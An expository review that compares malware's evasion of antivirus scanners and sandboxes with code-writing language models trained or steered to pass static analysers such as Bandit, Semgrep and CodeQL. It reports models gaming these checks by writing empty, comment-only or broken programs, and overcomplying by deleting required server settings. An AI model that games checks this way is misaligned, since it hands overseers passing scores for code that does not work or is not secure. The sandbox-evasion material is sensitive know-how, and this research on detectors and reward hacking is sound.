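By the late 1990s antivirus researchers were also running suspect programs to see what they did. In a prototype that Kephart and colleagues built at IBM, a customer's computer sent any suspicious program to an isolated machine full of decoy programs. Software there opened, copied and ran the decoys so that the virus would infect them. The system then extracted a signature from the infected decoys and sent it back to the customer, typically in under five minutes. The behavioural test therefore supplied the scanner with new signatures rather than replacing it. Programs that watched for virus-like behaviour on the user's machine had existed for years, but they raised false alarms, and Ször and Ferrie say they never became as popular as scanners.

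Malware can evade a sandbox by misbehaving only under conditions that the test doesn't meet. Changing its surface doesn't help if it still misbehaves during the test. ACG often replicated only on certain days, and Magistr, a Windows virus, infected nothing unless it had an active internet connection. Ször and Ferrie imagine a tester who runs thousands of samples on a Sunday and finds nothing because the virus spreads only from Monday to Friday. Such conditions can hide a virus even if its author never thought about sandboxes. But by 2004 the trade journal Virus Bulletin was explaining how a virus could look for signs of an emulator and change its behaviour if it found them.

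Malware authors also got this trick ready-made from protectors, tools that companies use to keep their software from being copied or taken apart. Protectors often combine packing with checks that interfere with dynamic analysis. Aonzo and colleagues describe the resulting "split personality": malware that detects signs of analysis may crash, stall or imitate a harmless program, and then attack when it reaches a real victim. Analysts call a check for the test environment a red pill and an attempt to hide that environment a blue pill, after the film *The Matrix*. Defenders have made sandboxes more realistic and compared a program's behaviour there with its behaviour on an ordinary machine. A difference is informative, but a match is weaker evidence, because the malware may not have attacked either time.

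### Costs, amateurs and old families

Detectors made a good disguise harder to write, and some virus writers broke their own programs trying. Whale, a virus from 1990, was so large and complicated that it mostly crashed the computer. Ször and Ferrie say that many polymorphic viruses never spread because of their bugs. These viruses are the closest thing in malware to empty compliance, since the effort to make them look different produced programs that didn't work.

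The work also became harder for defenders. In early 1993, the software company XTREE became the first major company to leave the antivirus business. Ször and Ferrie write that polymorphic DOS viruses put an end to some scanners.

The histories suggest that amateurs kept writing viruses even as evading detectors became harder, because they could copy solutions that experts had already found. The first serious virus-writing kits appeared in August 1992, and Solomon says they let anyone who could use a computer write a virus. Within a year, people had made dozens of viruses with them. Ször and Ferrie describe a similar pattern on Windows, where writing a new email worm took "cut and paste abilities" more than skill because the source code of earlier viruses was easy to find. The ARCV, a group of British virus writers, disappeared in 1992 after about three months because the police had arrested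 them.

Scanners also did little to make the old virus families obsolete. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) covers six years of infections among several hundred thousand PCs in large organisations. Brain, which reached the University of Delaware in 1987, faded because it could spread only from floppy disks and people had started using hard disks. Stoned, once the most common virus in the world, declined as computers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disks. Jerusalem, which infected program files, became rare after Windows 3.0 and 3.1 arrived. Windows often failed to start on a PC with such a virus, so users had to remove it even if they didn't know what it was.

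White and colleagues worked for a company that sold antivirus software, and they admit they would have liked to credit it with the decline. They rejected that explanation because even old scanners could detect all the common viruses, so scanners should have reduced every type. Yet Windows didn't interfere with viruses that infected the start-up area of disks, and these kept rising until they caused nearly 90 per cent of incidents in mid-1995. The most successful viruses of the time were ones that scanners already recognised, and they presumably survived on computers where nobody ran a scanner or kept it up to date. Outbreaks were substantially smaller within organisations that used scanners and managed incidents centrally.

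This comparison is about as close as the early history comes to a controlled experiment, because two kinds of virus faced the same scanners but Windows hindered only one of them. There is no similar comparison for the disguises, because nobody can observe what virus writers would have done without scanners. In his 2000 talk *Computer Virus-AntiVirus Co-evolution*, Nachenberg named new computing platforms as a driver of virus evolution alongside antivirus technology. The timing makes the link between scanners and some disguises convincing, as when malware writers changed packers each time an antivirus engine learned to handle the old one. The link is doubtful for others, such as the encryption in Cascade.

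The record is also incomplete, and the gaps are hard to fill. Researchers could describe only malware that had been caught, so the record may be missing the best disguises and any authors who gave up because detection had become too good. The authors it does cover wanted to spread viruses. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, they are like a student who has no interest in the subject and looks only for the easiest way to cheat. The history is therefore good evidence about which clues malware authors found easy to change and which took them longer, but it doesn't show how often someone with no wish to do harm would respond to a detector by writing a safer program.

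## What measurements of malware show about detectors over time

Researchers put large collections of malware through the same tests and compare the results across years. They do this because accounts of individual viruses can't show how common a disguise was or how quickly a typical detector went out of date.

### How common evasion became

In *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware*, Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022) examined 45,375 Windows samples from 2010 to 2019 for 92 techniques that malware uses to detect or obstruct sandboxes and other analysis tools. The share of evasive samples rose only slightly over that period, by 12 per cent, but the techniques changed a great deal.

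The *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, by Lorenzo Maffia and colleagues, covers 183,340 programs, including 20,000 malware samples from each year between 2016 and 2020. The researchers ran each program for five minutes and watched for 53 known evasive techniques. When a technique would have revealed to the program that it was being analysed, their tool gave it false information so that it would keep running. In 2016, 32.0 per cent of the malware that started used at least one technique. The share fell to 29.8 per cent in 2018 and reached 40.4 per cent in 2020. Among legitimate programs it was 8.4 per cent.

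These figures depend heavily on what counts as evasion. The four most common behaviours that might count were mostly not evasion. In about 92 per cent of tests, programs behaved the same whether or not the tool deceived them, and ordinary software also does these things for legitimate purposes, such as locating the mouse pointer to open a menu beside it. Maffia and colleagues left these four out of their results. Earlier studies that they review gave figures from 0.03 to 81 per cent, partly because each looked for something different.

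A change in evasion isn't always a response to detectors. In 2016 and 2017, the most common technique was to check for one type of virtual machine, a simulated computer of the sort that many sandboxes use. By 2020, it was no longer among the top 20. The researchers attribute this to companies moving their own servers onto virtual machines, which meant that malware that didn't run on one would have missed real targets.

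### Why classifiers lose accuracy

Many modern detectors are classifiers, which learn to tell malware from legitimate software by training on labelled examples of both. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues tested two published classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, in *TESSERACT* (2018). They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of which were malware. Both classifiers analyse an app's code without running it, so they are syntactic monitors.

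The researchers scored them with a measure called F₁, which combines the true positive rate, R, with precision, P, the share of flagged apps that really are malware:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1. When the researchers mixed the three years together and divided the apps at random into training and test sets, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, Drebin scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. Random division inflates the scores because it lets a classifier train on apps newer than those it is tested on, including close relatives of the malware in the test, while a classifier in real use can learn only from past apps.

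The proportion of malware in the test matters just as much. Some published scores came from collections that were mostly malware, whereas estimates of malware's share of all Android apps range from 6 to 19 per cent. With 90 per cent malware in both training and testing, the two classifiers had F₁ scores of 0.94 and 0.96, even when the training apps were older than the test apps. But flagging every app in such a test gives a precision of 0.9 and a true positive rate of 1, and so an F₁ of 0.95.

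Pendlebury and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy over time to concept drift, in which the software a classifier is used on comes to differ from the software it was trained on. Malware authors cause some of this drift by studying detectors and working around them. Drift also occurs as Android gains new functions, programmers adopt new tools and criminals take up new schemes. For example, if all the malware in the training data predates an Android function, a classifier can learn to treat that function as a sign of a legitimate app. It may then miss the first malicious app that uses the function, even if the app's author wasn't trying to evade detection.

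The scores from 2015 and 2016 don't show how much of the loss came from each cause. Retraining on newer samples is the usual remedy for both causes, but the extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even when retrained.

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) provide data in *EMBER2024* that separate the causes somewhat better. They collected 3.2 million files between September 2023 and December 2024, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDF documents. They trained a classifier on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the next 12, where it caught 94.5 per cent of the malware at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. They also tested it on 75 malware families absent from the training data, and on a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that were initially missed by every product on VirusTotal, a service that scans each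 submitted file with about 70 antivirus products.

| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| All malware from the following 12 weeks | 303,000 | 0.997 |
| Families absent from the training data | 2,709 | 0.899 |
| Files that every product first missed | 6,315 | 0.572 |

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the classifier's precision across all true positive rates. It tends to be lower when malware is rarer. All three tests used the same 303,000 legitimate files, but malware made up half of the files in the first test and only 1 or 2 per cent in the others, so the first score isn't directly comparable with the rest. The other two are comparable, and the classifier scored much lower on the challenge set even though malware was more common there. Another measure, which doesn't depend on the proportion of malware, is how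 often the classifier rates a random legitimate file as more suspicious than a random malicious one. It did so 0.3 per cent of the time with the ordinary test files and 4.6 per cent with the challenge set, about 15 times as often.

Twelve weeks of ordinary change therefore weakened this classifier only a little, at least on malware from families it already knew. The passage of time can't explain why the challenge set was hard for it either, because those files came from all 64 weeks, including the year that supplied the training data. Malware writers may have worked on the files until antivirus products stopped reacting, which would be a response to detectors, or the files may simply have been unusual. Joyce and colleagues selected them by the result of the scan, which doesn't show what the writers intended.

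### Unwanted software that passed as legitimate

Some software met the formal tests of legitimacy but kept doing things its users didn't want. It resembles evasive transparency more closely than malware that hides its code or checks for an analyst, which is only a loose match.

One such test is whether a program has a valid code signature. A company called a certificate authority checks a software publisher's identity and issues a certificate, which the publisher uses to sign its programs. Windows shows the publisher of a properly signed program as verified instead of displaying a warning. The signature is evidence that the named publisher released the program and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't guarantee that the program is harmless, although some antivirus products treat it as a reason for trust.

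Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015), in *Certified PUP*, analysed 356,000 suspicious Windows files from 2006 to early 2015, of which 142,000 were signed. Between 88 and 95 per cent of the signed files were potentially unwanted programs, such as ad injectors and clean-up tools of doubtful value, and the rest were outright malware. Of the signed unwanted programs, 99.8 per cent used certificates from real authorities, compared with 37 per cent of the signed malware. Kotzias and colleagues conclude that identity checks hindered malware writers somewhat but did not hinder the publishers of unwanted programs. These publishers could usually name a company, and one, OutBrowse, used 40 companies in six countries to obtain 97 certificates.

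Authorities can revoke a certificate after someone abuses it, but in that study they had revoked only 17 per cent of the certificates used to sign malware and 15 per cent of those used to sign unwanted programs. In *Certified Malware*, Kim, Kwon and Dumitras examined 189 properly signed pieces of malware and the 111 certificates behind them. They judged that 72 of the certificates had probably been stolen from legitimate publishers, and that authorities had issued another 27 to impostors or shell companies. A signature with a trusted timestamp stays valid after the certificate expires, so old malware can keep a valid signature indefinitely if nobody revokes the certificate. *Certified Malware* estimates that 80 per cent of the abused certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years.

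The problem has continued. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.2 million signed files that were malicious or unwanted, most of them signed after 2017. About 1.3 million were malware, and most of these had invalid signatures, which Windows can recognise. But 228,206 used certificates from public authorities, and 91,346 of those still passed Microsoft's signature check when the researchers tested them. Authorities had revoked 17.6 per cent of the certificates used on malware, compared with 24 per cent in Kim and colleagues' much smaller sample.

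Zhao and colleagues also found that abusers turned to costlier, valid certificates after 2012, "possibly" because Windows had begun to verify signatures. Files signed with such certificates were four times as common in 2017–2023 as in the seven years before. The timing is consistent with abusers responding to the filter, but the collection is skewed towards recent years, and the researchers don't separate the effect of that skew from a real increase.

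The other formal test is consent. Malware usually installs itself without the owner's knowledge. *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services*, by Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero, explains that unwanted programs ask for permission because most antivirus companies would otherwise class them as malware. The user agrees, "consciously or not". The paper reports that 54 per cent of 3.9 million computers had unwanted programs installed at some point between January 2013 and July 2014. The computers belonged to Symantec customers who had agreed to share data.

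Many of these programs arrived through pay-per-install networks, which pay the distributors of popular free software to bundle other programs with it. Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, monitored four of the largest networks for a year from January 2015 and reported the results in *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*. In one example, a single click on "accept" installed eight extra programs. They write that deceptive networks relied on such prompts to "nominally satisfy user consent requirements". In a typical week the networks distributed about 160 families of software, and at least one antivirus product flagged 59 per cent of them as unwanted. Judging by Google's browser warnings, there were more than 60 million attempted downloads a week through such networks, nearly three times the number for malware.

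Distributors also earned more from installations with nominal consent. In June 2016, networks paid them an average of $1.30 per installation in the United States, while Kotzias and colleagues cite earlier prices of 1 to 18 cents for silently installed malware. The prices come from different years and markets, but the gap gives some idea of how much a formally acceptable installation could be worth.

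Thomas and colleagues' study also comes closer than the others to separating responses to detectors from ordinary change. Over the year, the installers hardly changed how they communicated with their networks, and the researchers had to update their own monitoring software at most once per network. They attributed this stability to a lack of outside pressure. Google's browser warnings did put pressure on the sites that distributed the installers, and distributors replaced their web domains about every seven hours to avoid being flagged. The comparison is imperfect because the networks ran the installers, while thousands of independent distributors ran the sites. Still, both were in the same business at the same time, and the rapid changes occurred on the sites that were subject to detection.

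The rule against silent installation probably did some good, since a user who read the screen carefully could refuse. None of these studies can show how many publishers would have installed their programs silently without the rule. There is also little sign that it turned malware authors into publishers of unwanted programs, because the two kinds of software mostly spread through separate channels. Unwanted software has outlasted the Windows bundles of that period. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) found that between 10 and 24 per cent of 12 million Android devices encountered at least one unwanted app in the summer of 2019.

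The match with evasive transparency is only partial. "Unwanted" is a looser standard than "harmful", and antivirus companies disagree about which programs meet it. Thomas and colleagues counted a program as unwanted if one product flagged it, while Kotzias and colleagues required four. The tests were also narrower than people assumed. A publisher that gave its true name and showed a consent screen had met both requirements, but people were wrong to treat that as evidence about what the software would do.

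### Malware that uses AI

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) is a report by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells malware detection. Unit 42 gathered 405 samples with some connection to AI, from ransomware with a built-in language model to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in the file name. It then searched for them on Palo Alto Networks customers' computers and found 12. The other 97 per cent appeared only in sandboxes and public repositories, and many were researchers' demonstrations or samples that companies had used to test their own defences.

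Unit 42 reports that its products caught all 12 with existing methods, including sandboxes and behavioural monitoring. It argues that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs. One case supports the preference for behavioural monitors. The static detector at first missed a malicious recipe app, which reached more than 50 organisations, because the app carried a code signature. The products blocked it after behavioural analysis flagged its signer as unusual for those organisations and its contents as apparently packed, and a sandbox run confirmed that it was malicious.

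The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the evidence for it is thin. Seven of the 12 samples were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, compiled within six days in January 2025, and Unit 42 included another because it arrived alongside AI-branded lures. The list of 405 came from the company's own sandbox reports, VirusTotal and published research, so somebody had already identified every sample on it, which makes the perfect detection record less impressive. The customer data stop in June 2025, 14 months before the report appeared, and language models have become much better at writing code since then. The survey is reasonable evidence that AI-enabled malware was rare on these customers' computers in early 2025, but it can't show whether AI was helping anyone write malware that the products missed.

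### The malware that nobody has found

All of these studies have the same gap because they rely on detectors to decide what is malware. In EMBER2024, a file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it, and as benign if none does after a second scan at least 30 days later. Joyce and colleagues discard the files in between. The Android study used a similar rule. Malware that is disguised well enough is therefore either missing from the data or labelled benign. A classifier trained on such data learns to label files of this kind benign, and the test counts those answers as correct.

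Studies can count only the malware that somebody eventually caught, so detectors can appear to improve while they get worse. Suppose that in one year there are 1,000 malicious programs, of which detectors catch 900 at once and 60 later, and never catch 40. A study would include only the 960 that were caught, and would put the share that detectors first missed at about 6 per cent, when the true share is 10 per cent. The next year malware writers get better at hiding their programs, and detectors catch 700 out of 1,000 at once and 30 later, and never catch 270. The measured share falls to about 4 per cent, while the true share rises to 30 per cent.

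Nobody knows how large the missing group is. Zhao and colleagues, who counted a file only if at least three products flagged it, expect that few attacks escape all the products at once. That is plausible for malware that spreads widely, since more people have a chance to notice it, but less plausible for an attack on a single organisation. Malware caught late gives a rough idea of how long a program can escape notice. In their data, an average of 51 days passed between the signing of a piece of malware and its first detection on VirusTotal, and 66 days when the author had used a stolen key. Kim and colleagues found that malware signed with five certificates came to light only after the certificates had expired, and they believe it had circulated undetected for a long time.

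Maffia and colleagues' tool recognises only publicly documented evasion techniques, so it can miss others. Their collection included 3,769 samples from groups that mount long campaigns against chosen targets. Such groups tend to be skilled, but only 29.6 per cent of their malware that started appeared evasive, compared with 40.4 per cent for ordinary malware from 2020. The groups may have had less need to evade analysis, or they may have used techniques the tool couldn't recognise. An experimenter can settle this kind of question by planting the flaws in a set of programs herself, because she then knows which programs are bad before running any detector.

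## Experiments on code written to satisfy static analysers

Researchers who test code-writing models know more than malware researchers do about whether an analyser's verdict is correct. They give the models standard sets of tasks, called benchmarks, that tend to lead to particular security flaws. Many benchmarks include tests that try to exploit these flaws in the finished program, so researchers can compare the analyser's verdict with the results.

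The program also has to do its job. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines the useful result as J(c) = F(c) ∧ S(c), meaning that program c passes all the functional tests, F, and all the security tests, S. Security tests alone aren't enough, because a program that returns a fixed answer or leaves out the requested operation may never reach the step where the flaw would occur, so it can withstand a real attack as easily as it passes a scan.

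### How Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL judge code

Three analysers appear in most of these experiments. They all read a program without running it, and they usually link each alert to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. Bandit, which handles only Python, turns the program into a syntax tree and runs small checks on it. Semgrep compares the program with rules that look much like the code they match. CodeQL loads the program into a database and traces how data moves between functions.

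Suppose the order page builds its database command by pasting in whatever the customer types. An attacker can type part of a command instead of an order number and read other people's orders. This attack is called SQL injection. A pattern rule can match the line that pastes the text in. A tool that traces data can follow the text from the search box to the database and raise an alert if nothing along the way makes it safe. The usual remedy is a parameterised query, which passes the text to the database separately so that it can't act as a command.

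Analysers make many mistakes on code written by models. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, checked 1,080 generated samples by hand and found 61 per cent of them secure. Semgrep classified 60 per cent as secure and CodeQL 80 per cent. But only 65 per cent of Semgrep's reports and 61 per cent of CodeQL's matched the human verdict on the same sample, compared with the 61 per cent that would have matched if every sample had been labelled secure.

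CodeQL did little better in Le, Jang and colleagues' *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026). On code that three OpenAI models wrote for the CWEval benchmark, it flagged 34 per cent of the insecure programs and 18 per cent of the secure ones. If half of a developer's programs were secure, discarding everything flagged at those rates would raise the secure share to only about 55 per cent.

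Using several analysers helps somewhat, because they miss different flaws. For *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) checked a small sample by hand and found 21 vulnerable programs. CodeQL caught 2 of them, Bandit caught 3, and another analyser, Bearer, caught 9. A language model asked to judge the same code caught all 21 but also flagged every secure program in the sample.

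### Training the model

Some methods for producing secure code train the model, while others leave it unchanged and give it warnings as it works. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known training methods. SVEN learns a prefix, a set of numbers placed before the request to steer the model towards secure code. SafeCoder trains the model further on secure code. Neither rewards the model for passing an analyser, but their developers measured security with CodeQL, so a change that avoided CodeQL's alerts without making the code more secure would have looked like progress.

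Improvements learned from examples can also be narrow. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, made small direct changes to models using 710 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, which covered nine kinds of flaw. The share of programs that CodeQL passed rose by 15 to 25 per cent for those nine kinds, but the improvement didn't carry over reliably to 17 others. The edited models also became worse at ordinary programming, although a further round of training recovered much of that loss.

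In reinforcement learning, the reward can include the analyser's results. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) based 60 per cent of the reward on whether the program worked and 40 per cent on the absence of Bandit alerts. They tested each version of a small model on 20 programming problems. Bandit raised no alerts for any of the programs, including those from the version without reinforcement learning, and at most one program from each version passed any functional test. The pilot therefore can't show whether the security reward had any effect.

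Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained a much clearer result in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They built an analyser that traces data in the way described above, and trained models to pass it. In early experiments that rewarded only clean code, the model learned the simplest form of empty compliance, which was to write empty programs or nothing but comments. An empty program contains no flaws, so it earned the full reward.

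They later compared three rewards: the analyser's verdict alone, functional tests alone, and the two combined. For a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the analyser-only reward raised the share of clean programs on one general set of security tasks from 34 to 90 per cent. But the share of working programs fell from 28 to 16 per cent, and the share that were both clean and working rose only from 11 to 12 per cent.

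The same reward did much better on a set of database tasks where the only possible flaw was SQL injection. Every program came out clean, and the share that were both clean and working rose from 27 to 55 per cent. This is probably because a model can fix SQL injection with a parameterised query, a standard piece of code that leaves the rest of the program unchanged. The result fits the theory of effort and cheating, which suggests that a model will improve when improving is easy.

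Rewarding programs only for passing functional tests was no safer, and on the database tasks it cut the share of clean programs from 46 to 8 per cent. The combined reward gave the best results by far, with 60 per cent of programs clean and working on the general tasks and 85 per cent on the database tasks. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) also addresses the problem of empty programs, describing a reward that penalises code for being empty or much shorter than the model's original attempt.

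Yao and colleagues measured clean code with the same analyser they had used for training, so their figures may be too favourable. Le and colleagues trained two models of the same family on functional tests combined with that analyser, then scored the results with separate tests of function and security. On the separate tests, the smaller model's share of working and secure programs eventually fell, even though the training reward kept rising for both models. The final share was 39 per cent for the smaller model, which has 3 billion parameters, and 57 per cent for the larger one.

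Le and colleagues compared this reward with their own system, FALCON, which runs the program. A language model writes scripts that try to attack the code, and fixed rules then check the record of the run for signs that an attack succeeded. Training on FALCON's verdict and functional tests gave 49 per cent for the smaller model and 69 per cent for the larger. Adding FALCON to the analyser, or to a language model trained to rate code by reading it, raised the results to between 52 and 57 per cent for the smaller model and between 71 and 77 per cent for the larger. Combining the analyser with the rating model gave only 38 and 57 per cent, no better than the analyser alone. Both of those filters are based on the code's text, so the same features may get a program past both.

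### Giving the model warnings as it works

Feeding warnings back to the model is simpler, since it needs no training and works with models available only through a company's service. The model writes a program, the analyser checks it, and the model revises it in response to the warnings. Blyth, Licorish and Treude (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, did this with GPT-4o, using Bandit and Pylint, a general code checker. Security issues fell from more than 40 per cent to 13 per cent within ten rounds. Like any pass rate, that figure doesn't show how many of the programs were really repaired.

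Le and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback for GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on the 119 tasks in CWEval. They gave the model five rounds to revise its programs and never showed it the benchmark's own tests. The table gives the change in percentage points from the first round to the last.

| Source of feedback | Programs that the feedback source passed | Programs that worked and were secure |
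|---|---|---|
| FALCON's attacks | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Tests written by a language model | +11.8 | −1.7 |

CodeQL's gain was small but real, at about eight tasks. The language model that read the code approved many more programs by the end, although they were no more secure. Running the program didn't help by itself either. The last row also comes from running code, but a language model had to predict the correct output of each test, and it often seems to have been wrong. FALCON's developers designed the comparison, so the size of its lead warrants some caution, though they had no obvious reason to favour CodeQL.

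### Three benchmarks, three different results

Lunghi and colleagues ran the fullest study of feedback from analysers. They tested two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger, newer DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. All three wrote Python programs for three benchmarks, and the researchers measured the programs' security separately from the analysers that guided the models.

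In their main method, Steering, Semgrep checks the program after each new line. If it raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a suggested fix to the request, and has the model continue from there. The researchers compared Steering with a variant that puts the alert in a code comment, and with several older methods. These include FDSP, in which the model proposes repairs to a finished program until no alerts remain, and Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own work without any analyser.

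The first benchmark, RiskyPy, should have suited the analysers because it includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a typical solution. The 12 comparisons mentioned earlier come from this benchmark and cover four analyser-guided methods on each of the three models. The share of working programs without alerts rose by 12 to 48 percentage points, but security improved significantly in only two comparisons, both with DeepSeek. In seven of the other ten, the share of working and secure programs fell, though none of those falls was statistically significant.

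The table divides the programs into three groups, before and after Steering. The figures are percentages of all programs.

| Model | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 52.5 → 64.4 | 43.8 → 17.8 | 3.7 → 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 34.7 → 30.6 | 47.9 → 32.0 | 17.4 → 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 31.5 → 28.8 | 41.1 → 28.7 | 27.4 → 42.5 |

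Steering reduced the number of working but insecure programs for every model. Secure programs replaced nearly half of these with DeepSeek and broken programs replaced the rest, while with the Qwen models broken programs replaced all of them. The gap between satisfying the analyser and producing working, secure code was even wider when FDSP used Semgrep on the smaller Qwen model. The share of flagged programs fell from 74 to 1.4 per cent, but the share of programs that were working and secure also fell, from 31.5 to 27.4 per cent.

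The security verdicts on RiskyPy are uncertain because they came from a language model. On 50 programs that two software experts also judged, the experts agreed with each other on 66 per cent, and the model agreed with one expert on 74 per cent and the other on 72 per cent. Errors of this size could hide a small improvement in security, but they can't easily explain why analyser-clean programs increased so much more than secure ones.

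DeepSeek's improvement to 64.4 per cent is the study's main success, but the analyser doesn't account for all of it, since Self-Refine reached 63.5 per cent without one. The analyser's advantage was efficiency. Steering made the model write 1.7 times as much text as usual, while Self-Refine made it write 18 times as much.

In the second benchmark, BaxBench, an alert conflicts with the task. The programs are web servers, and the specification requires them to accept connections from other machines. Semgrep flags the setting that allows this, which is sensible for a server that should stay private. The models were asked to follow a suggestion only if it didn't conflict with the task. In 79 of the 83 cases where the alert came up and the original program worked, they removed the required setting anyway.

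A server with that setting removed typically accepts connections only from its own machine, so nobody outside can use it or attack it. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's servers that the benchmark's attacks broke into fell from 32 to 22 per cent, which would look like a success to someone who measured only security. But the share that worked also fell, from 66 to 48 per cent, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 39 to 29 per cent.

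Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. Human programmers tend to have the opposite problem, because they get so many false alarms that they stop reading the alerts. The models did not follow every alert. Another rule flags code that fetches web addresses supplied by a user, which many of the tasks require, and DeepSeek kept the flagged code in about half of the cases involving that rule. The researchers recommend removing conflicting alerts before they reach the model. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a system that first decides whether an alert is a false alarm, then either fixes the code or suppresses the alert. In one of its examples, following the analyser's documentation and deleting a field that appears unused breaks the program.

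On the third benchmark, SecEvalPlus, between 62 and 87 per cent of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. The analysers flagged at most 5.6 per cent of these insecure programs (5 out of 89, for the smaller Qwen model), so even perfect repairs to every flagged program would have left more than 94 per cent of the insecure ones unchanged. None of the methods significantly increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

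Most of the flaws in SecEvalPlus have no distinctive text for a rule to match, so the analysers missed the insecure programs before anyone asked a model to pass their checks. A developer who saw the same clean scans after months of training might suspect that the model had learned to hide its flaws, even though the analyser could never have found them.

### Programs that passed because they no longer worked

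PromSec, another method Lunghi and colleagues tested, produced the most extreme results. It scans a program with Bandit and, if Bandit raises alerts, uses a separate neural network to alter a graph of the program's structure. A language model then turns the altered version into a new request, and the cycle repeats until Bandit raises no alerts or the process reaches its limit on rounds.

Tessa and colleagues re-evaluated PromSec, SVEN and SafeCoder on a benchmark that tests both function and security. CodeQL rated 98.5 per cent of PromSec's programs secure, but 60 per cent didn't work. Only 15.5 per cent were secure and working when the researchers required CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the benchmark's tests to agree. CodeQL rated 66.3 per cent of SVEN's programs and 64.8 per cent of SafeCoder's secure, but only 7.0 and 10.2 per cent, respectively, met the combined standard.

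The 15.5 per cent figure for PromSec seems too high, because the benchmark's tests alone passed only 13.3 per cent of its programs, and a rule that requires several checks to agree can't pass more programs than any one of them does. The figures for SVEN and SafeCoder have the same problem. The true share for PromSec is probably about 13 per cent or lower, which doesn't change the conclusion.

The 98.5 per cent score may owe as much to what CodeQL misses as to anything PromSec did. PromSec used Bandit, not CodeQL, to decide when to stop, and CodeQL rarely raises an alert on this sort of code. When Dai and colleagues ran CodeQL on programs from unmodified models, nearly all of them passed.

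Tessa and colleagues also rewrote the comments in the programs as a novice's questions, to see whether informal wording would affect the results. The share of PromSec's programs that didn't work rose from 60 to 76 per cent, while CodeQL's score rose slightly to 99.6. In one failed program from the ordinary test, the code expected its input in the wrong form and crashed at once. In another, the model had written a sound routine for creating an encryption key, but as a free-standing script instead of the function the task required. The programs counted as not working therefore include some that a programmer could fix quickly.

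To look more closely at how programs broke, Dai and colleagues took working but insecure programs from DeepSeek-Coder, an older model, and applied each method to the same tasks. PromSec turned 43 per cent of the programs into ones that raised no alerts but didn't work. The researchers read all 63 of these by hand and found that in 58 (92.06 per cent) the vulnerable code was gone. The other five didn't follow the task. The 92 per cent applies only to these 63 programs, though people sometimes quote it as if it described all of PromSec's output.

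Removal was also the main cause for the other methods, accounting for 75 per cent of such cases with SVEN, 68 per cent with a method called CodeGuard+ and 60 per cent with SafeCoder. One CodeGuard+ program kept only its opening lines and the name of the function. Some outputs were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over. In a quarter of SafeCoder's 20 cases, the program didn't work and still had a vulnerability that the analysers had missed.

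PromSec also broke 70 per cent of the DeepSeek-Coder programs that were already working and secure. These had no flagged code to remove, so deleting dangerous code can't be the whole explanation. The method seems to damage programs in general, perhaps because repeatedly rewriting the request loses details of the task.

### Which failures were common, and when guidance helped

Lunghi and colleagues recorded the outcomes of 780 cases in which a rule interrupted a model during Steering, counting each rule once per program. In most cases, the alert remained at the end or the original program had already been secure. With DeepSeek, 64 cases ended in a working, secure program, 32 in a program that Steering had broken, and 28 in a working program that no longer raised the alert but was still insecure. With the two Qwen models combined, the figures were 16, 75 and 29.

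The programs that were still insecure are the closest thing in this study to evasive transparency, but most of them probably aren't examples of it. In 34 of the 57 cases, the alert concerned Python's standard tool for reading XML files. A model can fix that weakness by switching to a hardened version, so the program was probably still insecure because of another flaw that Semgrep hadn't flagged. The remaining 23 cases may include some flaws that the models rewrote into a less recognisable form. A clumsy repair would look the same, though, and nobody has shown that the models were trying to avoid detection.

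The XML rule also shows that guidance is worth having when the repair is a straightforward substitution. In response to this rule, DeepSeek produced 30 secure programs and broke 2, and even the larger Qwen model produced 9 and broke 6. The larger Qwen model did far worse with a rule against `eval`, a Python command that runs text as code, because removing `eval` usually means restructuring the program around it. It produced 2 secure programs and broke 23, while DeepSeek produced 21 and broke none under the same rule.

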